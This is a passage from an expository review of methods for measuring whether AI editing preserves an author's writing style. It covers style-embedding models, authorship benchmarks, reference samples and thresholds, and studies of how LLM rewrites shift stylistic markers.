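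They also devised a test of whether an embedding reflects style more than content. For example, with the anchor "cant make it thurs, sorry", one option is "I regret that I am unable to attend on Thursday", which has the same content in a different style. The other is "no idea where the keys went lol", which has a similar style but different content. A model passes if it places the anchor closer to the message about the keys. Random guessing would pass half the time. In the tests by Patel and colleagues, LUAR passed 3% of the time, the Wegmann model 22% and StyleDistance 29%, so even the models designed to ignore content usually placed the anchor closer to the message with the same content.

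The averages hide large differences between features. The Wegmann model passed 70% of the items on formality but only 2% of those on contractions, and StyleDistance passed 72% and 20%. Formality is closer to register than to voice, so these models best separate style from content on a feature that an author changes with the situation. Wegmann and colleagues report a much higher overall pass rate for their own model, 42%, mainly because most of their test items covered formality and complexity, while Patel and colleagues gave five features equal weight. When Patel and colleagues trained a version of StyleDistance only on synthetic data covering 34 of their 40 features, to test it on unfamiliar ones, its pass rate on contractions fell from 22% to zero.

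Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023), in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, give good reasons to think that LUAR doesn't mostly measure topic, despite its 3% result. In one experiment they trained models of the LUAR type on text with the nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs blanked out, which removed nearly half the words. The models were only slightly worse at finding authors, and sometimes better. This shows that such models can find authors without content words, but it doesn't show what the normal version relies on.

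Their other experiment did test the normal version. They ran people's Reddit comments through an automatic paraphraser, which kept most of the meaning but changed the wording, and then tried to match the paraphrases with other comments by the same people. They measured the results by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the right author comes first, 1/2 when they come second and so on, and averages these scores. LUAR's score fell from 0.263 to 0.026. The score of a model built to compare the meaning of sentences fell from 0.043 to the same 0.026. If LUAR had relied mainly on topic, the paraphrases should have lowered its score far less.

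These results are compatible. The test with the keys uses single sentences, and one option repeats the anchor's content exactly, whereas LUAR was designed for collections of comments on various subjects. Wang and colleagues argue that an author's style appears only over a fair amount of text, and they doubt that anyone can separate style from content completely. LUAR is therefore poorly suited to scoring an edit directly against its draft, since the two share content by design. Scoring both against a varied reference sample is much safer.

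### The trade-off in STEB

*STEB*, the Style Text Embedding Benchmark (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), compared 40 models on 96 datasets and found none that was best at everything. Two of its three creators had worked on LUAR or the Wegmann model. The table gives the results for one version of LUAR (LUAR-CRUD), the other two style models, and all-mpnet-base-v2, a model for comparing meaning. Retrieval is the mean reciprocal rank when searching for other texts by the same author. Content independence comes from tests like the one with the keys. The last two columns are AUCs for deciding whether two passages share an author.

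| Model | Retrieval | Content independence | Same author? (topic helps) | Same author? (topic doesn't help) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR-CRUD | 0.776 | 0.106 | 0.866 | 0.612 |
| Wegmann model | 0.459 | 0.323 | 0.794 | 0.656 |
| StyleDistance | 0.496 | 0.442 | 0.755 | 0.622 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.490 | 0.051 | 0.874 | 0.443 |

LUAR is far ahead at finding authors but far behind on content independence. The bottom row suggests why a model can do well on the first and badly on the second. The model in that row, built to compare meaning, found authors about as well as the two content-controlled style models, presumably because people return to the same subjects. When topic couldn't help, its AUC fell below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. LUAR's AUC also fell a long way, to just below those of the other two style models, though all three were then close together and none was good.

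StyleDistance's lead on content independence is partly an artefact of training on two of the eleven datasets in that test. Rivera Soto and colleagues say its lead over the Wegmann model shrinks to about two percentage points without those two datasets.

The independence score is also easy to misread. Simple counts of function words scored 0.095, lower than LUAR, even though few measures depend less on topic. This is probably because a sentence and its paraphrase share many function words as well as a subject, so the test penalises any sensitivity to shared wording. GPT-2 XL, an old general-purpose language model with no training in style, scored 0.291, almost as high as the Wegmann model, but its retrieval score was only 0.288. An embedding can ignore content by being insensitive to most things, so a high independence score is useful only if the model can also recognise authors.

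To check edits, I would give more weight to a model that recognises authors well, provided that the reference sample covers several topics, and use a content-controlled model as a second check. Baumler and colleagues similarly used LUAR for their main results and repeated the analysis with the Wegmann model, which gave effects in the same direction but of different sizes.

### Using a language model instead

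LambdaG asks how probable a text is under a small model of one author's grammar. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, do something similar with an LLM and a single example of the author's writing. To score an edited message against an old email, their method would go as follows:

1. Have an LLM rewrite both texts in a neutral style.
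2. Give a language model the neutral version of the old email, then the real one, as an example of how to turn neutral text into this author's style.
3. Give it the neutral version of the edited message.
4. Without generating anything, read off how probable the model considers each word of the actual edited message, and average the logarithms.

With $t_1$ for the old email, $t_2$ for the edited message and *N* for the neutral versions, the score is:

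$$\text{score}(t_2\mid t_1)=\log P\left(t_2\mid N(t_2);\;t_1,N(t_1)\right)$$

One method scores how well a language model predicts a text when given a neutral version of it and an example of the author's other writing. The neutral version supplies the content, so the example should help mainly with style. If the example is an old email full of "but" and "honestly", those words become less surprising in the text. Some texts are more predictable than others whoever wrote them, so the researchers subtract the score the text gets with no example, or compare its score with those it gets when other people's writing is the example. This correction seems essential for AI edits, since another model's smooth prose is probably easy for a language model to predict.

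The best version averaged an F1 score of 75 out of 100 on 11 verification datasets, compared with 70 for LUAR. Its lead was largest on two sets of fan fiction, at about 16 and 14 points. On the two Reddit sets that control most strictly for topic, it led by about 6 and 9 points. But this version used other people's texts from the same dataset, which Miralles-González and colleagues admit is not feasible in real use. With no example as the baseline, the method scored 70. It is also much slower than comparing embeddings.

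A simpler approach is to give an LLM judge some texts and ask which of them share a style or an author. Rivera Soto and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.2 on Amazon reviews. They gave the model a set of texts by one unnamed person and 100 candidate sets, and told it to rank all the candidates by how likely that person was to have written them and to include its reasoning. They also told it to analyze only style, disregard topic, and look for features such as modal verbs, punctuation, rare words, sarcasm and misspellings. GPT-5.2 ranked the right author first 59% of the time, compared with 83% for LUAR. The GPT-5.2 run cost $22.

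I don't think this settles much about judges in general. GPT-5.2 is from 2025, and newer models may well do better. Ranking 100 sets of reviews at once is also harder than saying which of two versions sounds more like someone's emails. And the judge had instructions to ignore topic, while LUAR could use it, and the STEB results show that topic helps on this task.

The prompt can make a large difference. Miralles-González and colleagues ran two published prompting methods on the same 24-billion-parameter model, and the methods had average F1 scores of 57 and 30. Anyone using a judge to check edits should therefore fix the prompt in advance and test it on texts of known authorship. It would also be sensible to hide which version is the draft and vary the order of the versions.

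### Choosing a model with a pilot

A benchmark can narrow the choice of model, but a pilot on the kind of text being studied is a better guide. Baumler and colleagues needed a model that worked on the personal texts in their study, and they had two unassisted texts from each participant. For each text, they had six models rank 81 candidates: the same person's other text and one text from each of the other 80 people. Where they could, they avoided candidates written for the same task, so that a model couldn't succeed just by matching one apology with another.

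| Model | Right author ranked first | Right author in top eight |
|---|---|---|
| LUAR-MUD | 45% | 83% |
| LUAR-CRUD | 35% | 78% |
| Multilingual style model | 29% | 70% |
| Wegmann model | 28% | 65% |
| StyleDistance | 25% | 60% |
| SAURON | 23% | 50% |
| Chance | 1% | 10% |

The two versions of LUAR differ in their Reddit training data. LUAR-CRUD was slightly better than LUAR-MUD at finding authors in STEB (0.776 against 0.757), but LUAR-MUD was clearly better here. StyleDistance came top in STEB when the benchmark's creators weighted the results by a formal definition of style, but it came fifth out of six here. Someone who picked a model from the published rankings could easily have ended up with a worse one for this job.

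The same procedure would work for an editing tool. Its developers would need several dozen people to each provide at least two unassisted texts of the kind and length that the tool will edit. They should first remove names and signatures, or the models may match texts by those. Other details can still link an author's texts. Baumler and colleagues asked participants to make up the details in their texts, and anyone who invented the same partner for both their vows and their apology would have been easier to match.

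The pilot should also process texts exactly as the finished tool will. Most models accept only a limited amount of text at once, so developers must either truncate long documents or split them into chunks and average the chunks' embeddings. In STEB's comparison of five models on Dutch, Greek and Spanish texts, the multilingual model ranked first with truncation and fourth with averaging.

LUAR-MUD did far better than chance, but for 55% of the texts it scored at least one stranger's writing as closer than the writer's own. It could still be useful for comparing a draft with its edit, which is a different task. But if someone's edited apology scores as less like them than a stranger's letter does, the editing may not be the cause, because their unassisted apology might have scored no better.

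## Finding the author's normal range

One has to score the writer's other unassisted texts against one another to find out how well an unassisted apology would have scored. The spread of those scores is the writer's normal range. Scores between texts by different people are a second reference point, the different-author level. Both are needed to judge whether a similarity of 0.7 is good or bad.

Sawant (2026), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, measured the similarity between blog posts by the same person and between posts by different people. With LUAR, the averages were 0.756 for the same person and 0.626 for different people, so a score of 0.7 would be a little low for the author but higher than a typical stranger's. With a simpler measure, the cosine similarity of 60 function-word counts, the averages were 0.742 and 0.695, so a score of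 0.7 would be about average for a stranger.

Strangers score as high as 0.626 partly because they are all writing blog posts in English. Most of the scale from 0 to 1 therefore goes unused, and a drop of 0.1, which looks small, is three quarters of the gap between the author's score and a stranger's.

### Building the reference sample

A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Gather the author's earlier writing of the same kind as the drafts, from the last year or two if possible.
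2. Take out anything that AI helped to write, along with signatures, quoted messages and templates.
3. Hold back some of the texts and score each one against the rest, in exactly the way the tool will score drafts and edits. These are the same-author scores.
4. Score similar texts by other people against the author's sample in the same way. These are the different-author scores.
5. Choose a threshold between the two sets of scores, then check it on texts that played no part in choosing it.

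Step 3 needs more texts than one might expect. With 20 emails, scoring each against the other 19 gives only 20 scores. Comparing every pair gives 190, but each email appears in 19 of those pairs, so a single unusual email can distort the result. A threshold meant to reject only the lowest 5% of the author's own texts would depend on very few scores, since 5% of 20 is one email. With so few texts, it would probably be better to estimate the spread of scores from many writers and only the average from this author.

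The other people in step 4 should be writing the same kind of thing as the author. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested 50 models on writing in ten languages and 66 genres, and the best one separated same-author from different-author pairs with an AUC of 0.968. But the different-author pairs were all the mismatched pairs in the pool, so many of them presumably matched, say, a Korean news story with an English forum post. Searching the same pool was much harder, and the best model placed a text by the right author among its top five, out of 21,808 candidates, only 26% of the time. If an editing tool compared the author with people this easy to rule out, its different-author level would be too low and almost any edit would look faithful.

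Cleaning matters most for email. When Malik and Awan removed sign-off names and quoted text from workplace emails, LUAR's accuracy at identifying the sender among 20 people fell from 71% to 58%. The same cleaning made no difference to its accuracy on blog posts. Editors usually leave a signature alone, so including it would raise an edit's score no matter how much the rest of the email had changed.

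AI-edited texts are a worse problem because they pull the reference sample towards the style that the check is meant to catch. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates the share of text in scientific peer reviews that LLMs had substantially modified. The estimate rose sharply at several machine-learning conferences after ChatGPT was released in November 2022, but did not rise significantly at the Nature Portfolio journals. The date of a text is therefore only a rough guide to whether AI was involved. Using ChatGPT to fix typos and grammar barely raised the estimate, so this method would miss texts that AI had only lightly corrected.

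Detectors can help screen writing samples for AI text, but they can't certify that a sample has none. *MixDetect* presents its estimates as supporting evidence rather than proof, and warns that they may vary with the domain and writing style. False alarms could also remove the author's most polished writing and leave a range that is too narrow. Asking the author is usually simpler. An editing tool could also save each draft before changing it, to build a sample free of AI text over time, at least for people who don't paste in text from another assistant.

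### How much text is enough

Published estimates of how much text is needed for reliable attribution vary widely. Wang cites a 2015 study by Maciej Eder that put the minimum at about 5,000 words for English novels and 2,500 for Latin prose. Few emails reach 5,000 words, and at 1,000 words more than 60% of the study's attributions were wrong.

Kiefer, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *GerAV*, report far better results on German posts from Reddit and Twitter. Their F1 scores rose from about 0.78 at 25 words to nearly 1 at 900. The task was easier than Eder's, since the models only had to determine whether two texts had the same author, and half of the pairs did. Answering yes every time would give an F1 score of 0.67, so 0.78 is only a modest improvement on no analysis at all. The scores for long texts may also be too high. Most of the longest texts were probably made from many posts by one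 person, which the researchers had joined in random order and then split in two, so the two halves would often have been about the same subjects.

These results suggest that a 25-word message is too short to judge on its own, and that a few hundred words can be enough for a trained model when the texts are otherwise well matched. They don't establish a single minimum that suits every measure.

Pooling short texts makes it much easier to recognize their author. With LUAR, Sawant's AUC rose from 0.76 when comparing single posts to 0.96 when comparing groups of five. Malik and Awan found that eight pooled messages were enough to identify all 20 bloggers from their original writing. A tool can always pool the reference sample, but it can pool the edits only if it waits until there are several. It could then judge how an assistant treats someone's writing in general, but not whether a single edited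 email still sounds like them.

The texts in the normal range should be about as long as the drafts. Cutting up long documents is a poor way to get them, because short messages differ from long documents in more than length. Wang cites a finding that sentence length varies much less in tweets than in web prose, with standard deviations of 6.4 and 21.4. Malik and Awan avoided truncating messages because AI assistants partly reconstruct the missing text.

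### Changes of genre, topic and time

A change of genre seems to make authors harder to identify than a change of topic does. In an experiment that Wang describes, 21 students each wrote in six genres on six topics. A program trained on five of the topics identified the writers 94% of the time on the sixth. When it was trained on five of the genres, it identified them 82% of the time in the sixth.

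Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, looked at which habits survive a change of genre. They collected reviews, forum posts and fan fiction by the same people on one German website and measured more than 4,000 features of style. For each feature *f*, they computed a stability score:

$$\text{Stability}(f)=1-\frac{\sigma_{\text{within}}(f)}{\sigma_{\text{between}}(f)}$$

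The numerator of the fraction is how much the feature varies when one author changes genre. The denominator is how much it varies between authors, plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. A positive score means that the feature varies more between authors than it does when one author changes genre. Between reviews and forum posts, 85% of features had a positive score, but between reviews and stories only 48% did. The most stable features also changed from one pair of genres to another, so no single list of habits holds for every genre.

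Comparing two texts from the same genre is also harder in some genres than in others. With every text 500 words long, the best F1 score was 0.86 for reviews and 0.74 for both stories and forum posts. A threshold based on someone's reviews would probably be wrong for their forum posts, even if the posts were just as long.

Smaller changes in the writing situation can also affect style. Wang describes a study that compared 18 people's existing formal writing with new essays they typed into a web browser. Twelve of 15 common style measures differed, and the online essays had simpler words and shorter sentences. If a study takes its reference sample from people's old documents and its drafts from an online task, part of the apparent loss of voice will be present before any AI edits the text. Researchers can account for this by collecting some unedited writing under the same conditions. Baumler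 and colleagues had each participant choose six personal writing tasks, then randomly assigned which ones they would write alone and which they would start from an LLM's draft. The unassisted texts came from the same session and interface as the others.

The best way to keep topic from distorting the measured range is to use writing samples on several topics. In a set of experiments that Wang reviews, each program was trained on four documents per author and then tested on identifying who wrote documents on a new topic. In all 24 comparisons, programs did better when the four documents covered several topics than when they covered one. In one comparison, accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.4%. For the writer of the rota message, four emails about different things would be more useful than four about rotas.

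An author's style also changes over time. In *When Writing Style Drifts*, the F1 score was 0.90 for pairs of reviews written within a year of each other and 0.69 for pairs written nine to ten years apart. Scores for stories and forum posts fell by only about 0.08, though they started lower and had less room to fall.

Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent yet Contextual*, studied 40,000 people who wrote Reddit comments, novels, mailing-list emails or Wikipedia text. For everyone except the novelists, they built a model of each person's style from 50 early documents and tested it on later ones. On Reddit and the mailing lists, writers became much harder to recognise within two years. A new model built from later documents recognised other texts from the same period well, so the writers had moved to a different style that was just as consistent as the old one.

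Recent writing is the best match for a new draft, but it is also the most likely to have been written with help from AI. Writing from before ChatGPT avoids that problem, but by December 2026 it was all at least four years old. Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues found no general fall in accuracy on texts from 2023 to 2025. This doesn't establish that recent writing is safe to use, because they didn't know which of those texts involved AI, and they suggest that fan-fiction writers' reservations about AI may have kept its use low. A practical compromise is to use recent texts that the author remembers writing alone, and to compare them with older ones for suspicious changes, such as a sudden increase in the use of "moreover".

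### One author, several ranges

Most people don't have a single normal style. When Yadav and colleagues let their models describe each author by several clusters of style embeddings instead of one, only 21% of authors were best described by a single cluster, while 61% needed two to four and 18% needed five or more. Using several clusters made the models considerably better at recognising authors. The researchers acknowledge that some clusters may reflect topic, but the improvement also appeared with StyleDistance, which is less sensitive to topic than most style embeddings.

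A tool that averages all of someone's writing can therefore misrepresent their style. Suppose a manager writes breezy messages to the team and stiff reports to the board. The average is a style in between that the manager never uses, and it may be closer to the style of a colleague who writes everything in a moderately friendly tone. Comparing an edited report with the manager's other reports would be better. About 20 documents seem to be enough to show how many styles an author has, because the average number of clusters stopped rising around there. Describing each style well would presumably take more.

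Some parts of a text are also less typical of their author than others. In 10,000 novels, passages near the beginning and end were the hardest to recognise, and passages just before the middle the easiest. The researchers attribute this to the conventions of openings and endings. If the same is true of reports, an edited introduction should be compared with other introductions. Replies don't seem to be less typical of their author. In the mailing-list emails, they were slightly easier to recognise than messages that started a conversation, and they showed no meaningful shift towards the other person's style.

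### Sawant's levels and the cost of a threshold

Sawant's study gives enough detail to work out what a threshold can achieve. It used 50 bloggers, each with at least 250 posts and an average length of at least 100 words. An LLM first summarised what each chosen post was about, without describing how the blogger had written it. Another model, Qwen 3 32B, then wrote a new post from the summary in one of four ways:

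- with no personalisation, as a control
- with five of the blogger's real posts as examples
- from a description of the blogger's style that an LLM had drawn up
- with the blogger's posts, contrasting posts by other people, and measurements of the blogger's style

There were five posts for each blogger and method, or 1,000 texts in all. LUAR then compared groups of five texts with the blogger's real posts.

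| Compared with a blogger's real posts | Average LUAR similarity |
|---|---|
| Other posts by the same blogger | 0.756 |
| Posts by other bloggers | 0.626 |
| Generated with five examples | 0.508 |
| Generated from a style description | 0.502 |
| Generated with contrasting examples | 0.494 |
| Generated with no personalisation | 0.484 |

Every method scored below the different-author level, so on this measure the imitations were less like the blogger's writing than the writing of another blogger picked at random was. Personalisation had some effect, as the average similarity between generated texts was 0.932 when they imitated the same blogger and 0.858 when they imitated different ones. But all the imitations stayed closer to the model's own style than to any human's. A smaller test with a second model, GLM-4 32B, gave scores between 0.417 and 0.576.

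These texts were generated from summaries rather than edited from drafts, so they contain none of the blogger's sentences. Their scores measure how far a model's own writing is from the blogger's, and an edited draft would normally score much higher. The two human levels are more useful for checking edits because they show the gap between sounding like oneself and sounding like somebody else.

The AUC figures show how much the two sets of scores overlap. Assume that the same-author and different-author scores each follow a normal curve and that both curves have the same spread. If *d* is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal curve that lies below *x* standard deviations from its average, then:

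$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

An AUC of 0.76, for single posts, gives a *d* of 1.00. An AUC of 0.96, for groups of five, gives 2.48.

Suppose a tool should wrongly reject only 5% of the author's own texts. The threshold then has to be 1.645 standard deviations below the same-author average, and the share of other people's texts that still pass is:

$$\text{share that pass}=\Phi(1.645-d)$$

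This is Φ(0.645), or about 74%, with one post and Φ(−0.83), or about 20%, with five. The gap of 0.130 between the five-post averages is 2.48 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.052. The five-post threshold is 0.756 − 1.645 × 0.052, or about 0.67. Sawant reports the averages only for groups of five, so the same calculation isn't possible for a single post.

A check on one blog post that rarely rejects the real author's work would therefore accept nearly three quarters of other people's posts. An edit could remove everything distinctive about the author's writing and still pass if the result read like another human blogger's work. The same kind of check would easily detect fully generated text, at least with five posts, because even the best imitations averaged 0.508.

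A stricter threshold rejects more of other people's writing, but also more of the author's own. Both papers by Kiefer and colleagues set thresholds for similarity scores with Youden's J statistic, which maximizes the share of same-author pairs accepted plus the share of different-author pairs rejected. Under the same assumptions, that threshold is halfway between the two averages, at about 0.69 for five posts. It would reject 11% of the author's own texts and accept 11% of other people's. With one post, both figures would be 31%. That balance suits a benchmark, where the two mistakes are equally bad, but an editing tool that questioned 31% of the author's genuine emails would soon annoy people.

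These percentages are rough because the true curves may be lopsided or differ in spread. They are also averages over 50 bloggers. Yadav and colleagues found that Reddit users who posted in only a few communities were much easier to recognise than those who posted in many. A single threshold for everybody would probably produce more false alarms for people who write in many different ways.

### Words the editor left alone

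When an AI editor rewrites only part of a text, measuring the whole text can hide how much that part changed. Suppose someone uses "but" 9 times per 1,000 words, and an editor rewrites a fifth of a long report, removing every "but" from that part. The rate for the whole report falls to about 7.2. If the standard deviation between writers is 2, as in the earlier example of Delta, the rate for the whole report has fallen by only 0.9 standard deviations, while the rate in the rewritten part has fallen by 4.5.

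Sawant came across a similar effect by accident. The simplest way to give the model a topic was to show it the first sentence of the real post. An LLM judge then assessed whether each result could plausibly be by the same author. It accepted 50% of the texts written without personalisation when the model had seen the first sentence, but only 22% when the model had worked from a summary. It accepted just 30% of the bloggers' own posts, so one leaked sentence made generic text look more authentic than real posts, though perhaps partly because the judge was not very good. An AI editor usually sees the author's entire draft and may keep most of it.

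For this reason, an edit's score means little without the draft's. Suppose the five-post levels above apply, with the threshold at 0.67. If a set of drafts scores 0.80 and the edited versions score 0.70, the edits pass, but the drop covers about three quarters of the gap between the author's level and a stranger's. If another set of drafts scores 0.65, perhaps because they are unusually formal, and the edited versions score 0.66, the edits fail even though the editor has moved the drafts slightly towards the author's usual style. Whether a drop is large depends partly on how much ordinary revision moves the score. If the author has kept the first and final versions of some older texts, comparing their scores gives a rough idea of this.

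It also helps to score the changed passages on their own, before and after editing, against the same reference sample. Comparing only the edited version with the author's average would be misleading, because the editor probably picked the clumsiest or most unusual sentences, which may never have been typical of the author. A single edit will rarely change enough words for a reliable score, so a tool would need to pool the changed passages from many edits, keeping emails separate from reports.

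## What tests of AI rewriting have found

Researchers have tested AI editors by giving them thousands of texts and scoring the results, but mostly without a normal range to compare against. They have therefore learned more about how AI editing affects writing in general than about how it affects any one person's voice.

### What a sound test needs

The drafts should be real and unpolished, with their errors left in, rather than published articles. Each writer should also have other unassisted writing for comparison.

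Researchers should test instructions ranging from "fix the grammar" to "rewrite this" and publish the exact wording. In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, the instruction labelled "minimal" was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which doesn't limit the model to minimal edits.

A model can edit the same draft differently each time, so the test needs repeated runs. When van Nuenen had models rewrite 50 stories three times each, the median reliability of the style measures was 0.83, where 1 would mean that the choice of run made no difference. Van Nuenen also reports that most measures exceeded 0.90, which seems inconsistent with that median. A reliability of 0.83 is good enough for averages over hundreds of texts, but a single run is weak evidence about a single email.

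Any editor changes a text, so a human editor should work on the same drafts under the same instructions. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a loss of voice comes from the AI in particular or from editing in general.

A test of voice preservation also has to check that the edit fixed the errors, because an editor that returned every draft untouched would preserve the voice perfectly. It has to check that the meaning survived too, usually by comparing embeddings from a model built for that purpose. Van Nuenen's rewrites had an average similarity to their originals of between 0.84 and 0.90, depending on the model, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. But an edit can reverse a claim and still score high, as with the swapped "perks" and "cons" in the student's essay, so people should read at least a sample. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of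 Linguistic Diversity*, had four of their own team rate 20 pairs of texts for similarity of meaning, and the average was 2.97 out of 3.

No published test discussed here has all of these features. The table compares the four most useful ones.

| Study | Drafts | Models | Human revisions for comparison? | Other writing by the same authors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Nuenen | 300 personal stories | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | No |
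| Sourati and colleagues (main rewriting experiment) | 1,000 Reddit stories, 1,000 scientific abstracts | GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B, Gemini Pro | No | No |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | 86 student essays | GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku | Yes, by the students | No |
| Malik and Awan | 380 blog posts, emails and news articles | Qwen2.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini Flash | No | Yes |

All four start from a human draft, unlike the post-editing that Baumler and colleagues studied.

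### Shared shift, lower variety and lost habits

These studies measure three different things that are easy to confuse. Suppose three writers use "but" at different rates per 1,000 words, and three editors each revise all three writers' work.

| | Ana | Ben | Cara | Average | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Editor 1: shared shift | 1 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
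| Editor 2: lower variety | 6 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Editor 3: scrambled habits | 12 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Editor 1 makes every writer sound less like themselves but preserves the differences between them. Editor 2 makes the writers more alike, though Ben, who was already average, keeps his voice. With Editor 3, none of the writers keep their habit, but the average and the gap between writers stay the same, so a study that reported only those two figures would find no effect. Only a comparison with each writer's own texts would reveal the loss.

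### The direction of the shift

The evidence for a shared shift is strong. Van Nuenen took 300 first-person stories, averaging 244 words, from a collection of transcribed oral histories, written recollections and social media posts. Each of the three models rewrote every story under three instructions, producing 2,700 rewrites. The instructions were to improve the story while preserving its meaning, to improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone", and simply to rewrite it.

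Under the plain "improve" instruction, each of the 13 markers moved in the same direction in all three models, and all 39 changes were statistically significant. The table gives the averages across the models. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the values, and a value of 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

| Marker | Change | Effect size |
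|---|---|---|
| Share of the text taken up by the 50 commonest words | −11.5% | −1.76 |
| Honoré's R (vocabulary richness) | +32.7% | +1.74 |
| MTLD (vocabulary diversity) | +52.7% | +1.59 |
| Word length | +8.5% | +1.50 |
| Commas | +66.6% | +1.40 |
| Variety of three-character runs | +3.2% | +1.37 |
| Function words | −8.4% | −1.13 |
| Dashes | +325.7% | +1.12 |
| Yule's K (vocabulary repetition) | −19.9% | −0.91 |
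| Emotion words | +14.4% | +0.58 |
| First-person pronouns | −8.6% | −0.57 |
| Contractions | −31.4% | −0.48 |
| Sentence length | +7.1% | +0.33 |

An effect of 1.50 for word length means the average rewrite had longer words than about 93% of the originals, assuming word lengths follow a normal curve. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. In one story about a break-up, GPT-5.4 changed "I can't stop crying" to "I cannot stop crying".

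The models also changed how people told their stories. The rewrites had fewer words like "because" and fewer phrases in which the narrator acts, such as "I walked". They had more abstract nouns and more phrases of hindsight, such as "looking back".

Not all of the effect sizes are comparable. Van Nuenen scaled the effect sizes for contractions, pronouns and emotion words by the spread of the changes, and those for the other ten markers by the spread of the texts themselves. The averages over all 13 markers therefore mix two scales and are useful mainly for comparing models and instructions.

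Text length is a more serious problem. *Length Dependence of Vocabulary Richness* (Zechner, 2023) confirmed on Swedish texts that a number of vocabulary measures depend on length, and several of the largest effects in the table come from such measures. The measure with the largest effect may also depend on length, because the paper behind the table defines it in one place by each text's own 50 most common words and in another by those of the whole collection. Under the first definition, lengthening a text tends to lower the score even if the style stays the same.

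The rewrites almost certainly differed in length from the originals. Claude's had about nine more sentences, and longer ones on average, so they must have been longer overall. GPT-5.4's and Gemini's had four or five fewer sentences, so they were probably shorter. These differences would have moved a length-sensitive marker in opposite directions for different models, yet every marker moved the same way. The direction of the shift is therefore probably real, but its size is doubtful for the vocabulary markers. Comparing passages of equal length would resolve this doubt.

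On average, GPT-5.4 moved each of 12 markers in the same direction across oral histories, recollections and Reddit posts. The 13th marker, contractions, fell in the oral histories but rose in the other two. The editor may therefore add informality that some writers don't normally use.

### Do people edit this way too?

Unlike Van Nuenen's study, the one by Abdulhai and colleagues compared AI revisions with human ones. In 2021, before ChatGPT's release, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received feedback from an expert and revised their essays. The researchers gave three models the same first drafts and feedback.

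The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%, while the models, asked for a general revision, cut pronouns by 40–60% and increased adjectives by 57–90%. The researchers also measured how much the mix of words changed, on a scale where 0 means that the proportions of all words stayed the same. Most student revisions scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while Claude Haiku, which distorted meaning the least of the three models, averaged 0.476.

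This fall in pronouns is much larger than the 9% fall in first-person pronouns in the personal stories. It is easier to give an opinion about cars without saying "I" than to tell a story about oneself without it. The two studies also counted different sets of pronouns.

The researchers then used embeddings to plot each essay by meaning before and after revision. The students' revisions moved the essays short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them farther, in much the same direction, into a region with no human essays. This is good evidence of a shared shift, but mostly in content, because all the essays were about one question and the models tended to push them towards support for self-driving cars.

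The human comparison is also limited because the students were revising their own essays. People presumably change their own sentences less than a professional copy editor would, so the study doesn't establish how AI compares with human editing.

Two other studies suggest that the shift is less uniform than van Nuenen's table implies. Shan and colleagues analysed 273,420 AI edits of Wikipedia articles, how-to guides, scientific abstracts and Reddit posts. Vocabulary diversity rose only slightly. The main effect was a change in the proportion of content words, and the traces of editing varied with the type of edit and the model. The sources may explain part of the difference, since a Wikipedia article is already close to the style that models tend to produce. *The Cost of Perfect English* (2026) had four models polish essays by second-language students. All four removed most of the rhetorical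 questions and the pronouns that engage the reader. They differed in how they treated hedges like "perhaps", sometimes removing them and sometimes adding them.

### Asking the editor to keep the voice

In van Nuenen's experiment, asking the model to preserve the author's voice reduced the change, but most of it remained. The table gives the average effect size over the 13 markers, ignoring direction.

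| Model | "Improve" | "Rewrite" | "Improve" and preserve the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |
| Average | 1.11 | 1.16 | 0.76 |

Dropping the word "improve" from the prompt made almost no difference, so the models weren't simply responding to a hint that the story was bad. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect by 32%. The choice of model mattered more, since GPT-5.4 changed the stories less without that request than either of the other models did with it.

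That ranking depends on the measure, though. Van Nuenen also used GPT-2, a much older model, to calculate perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. GPT-5.4 changed the markers least but produced the most predictable prose. Its rewrites had 22.6% lower perplexity than the originals, compared with 9.4% for Claude's and 4.5% for Gemini's.

The voice request protected some habits much better than others:

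| Habit | What happened with the voice request |
|---|---|
| Contractions | Almost no change on average |
| Describing actions and perceptions | Almost no change on average |
| Abstract nouns | Effect reduced by 76% |
| Emotion words, word length | Effects reduced by about 55% |
| Phrases of hindsight | Effect reduced by 33% |
| "Because" and other causal words | Effect reduced by 17% |
| First-person pronouns, function words | Effects reduced by only 10–15% |

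Vocabulary diversity still rose by 35%. The average change in contractions was near zero, but GPT-5.4 and Claude overcorrected and now used slightly more of them than the authors had.

Van Nuenen suggests that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. The results for emotion words and function words fit this explanation, but those for contractions don't, because the models had been removing them and largely stopped when asked. Phrases of hindsight don't fit either, because the models kept adding them. Another possibility is that the models preserve the features people commonly associate with voice, such as contractions and emotional tone, but not function words. First-person pronouns don't fit this explanation well either.

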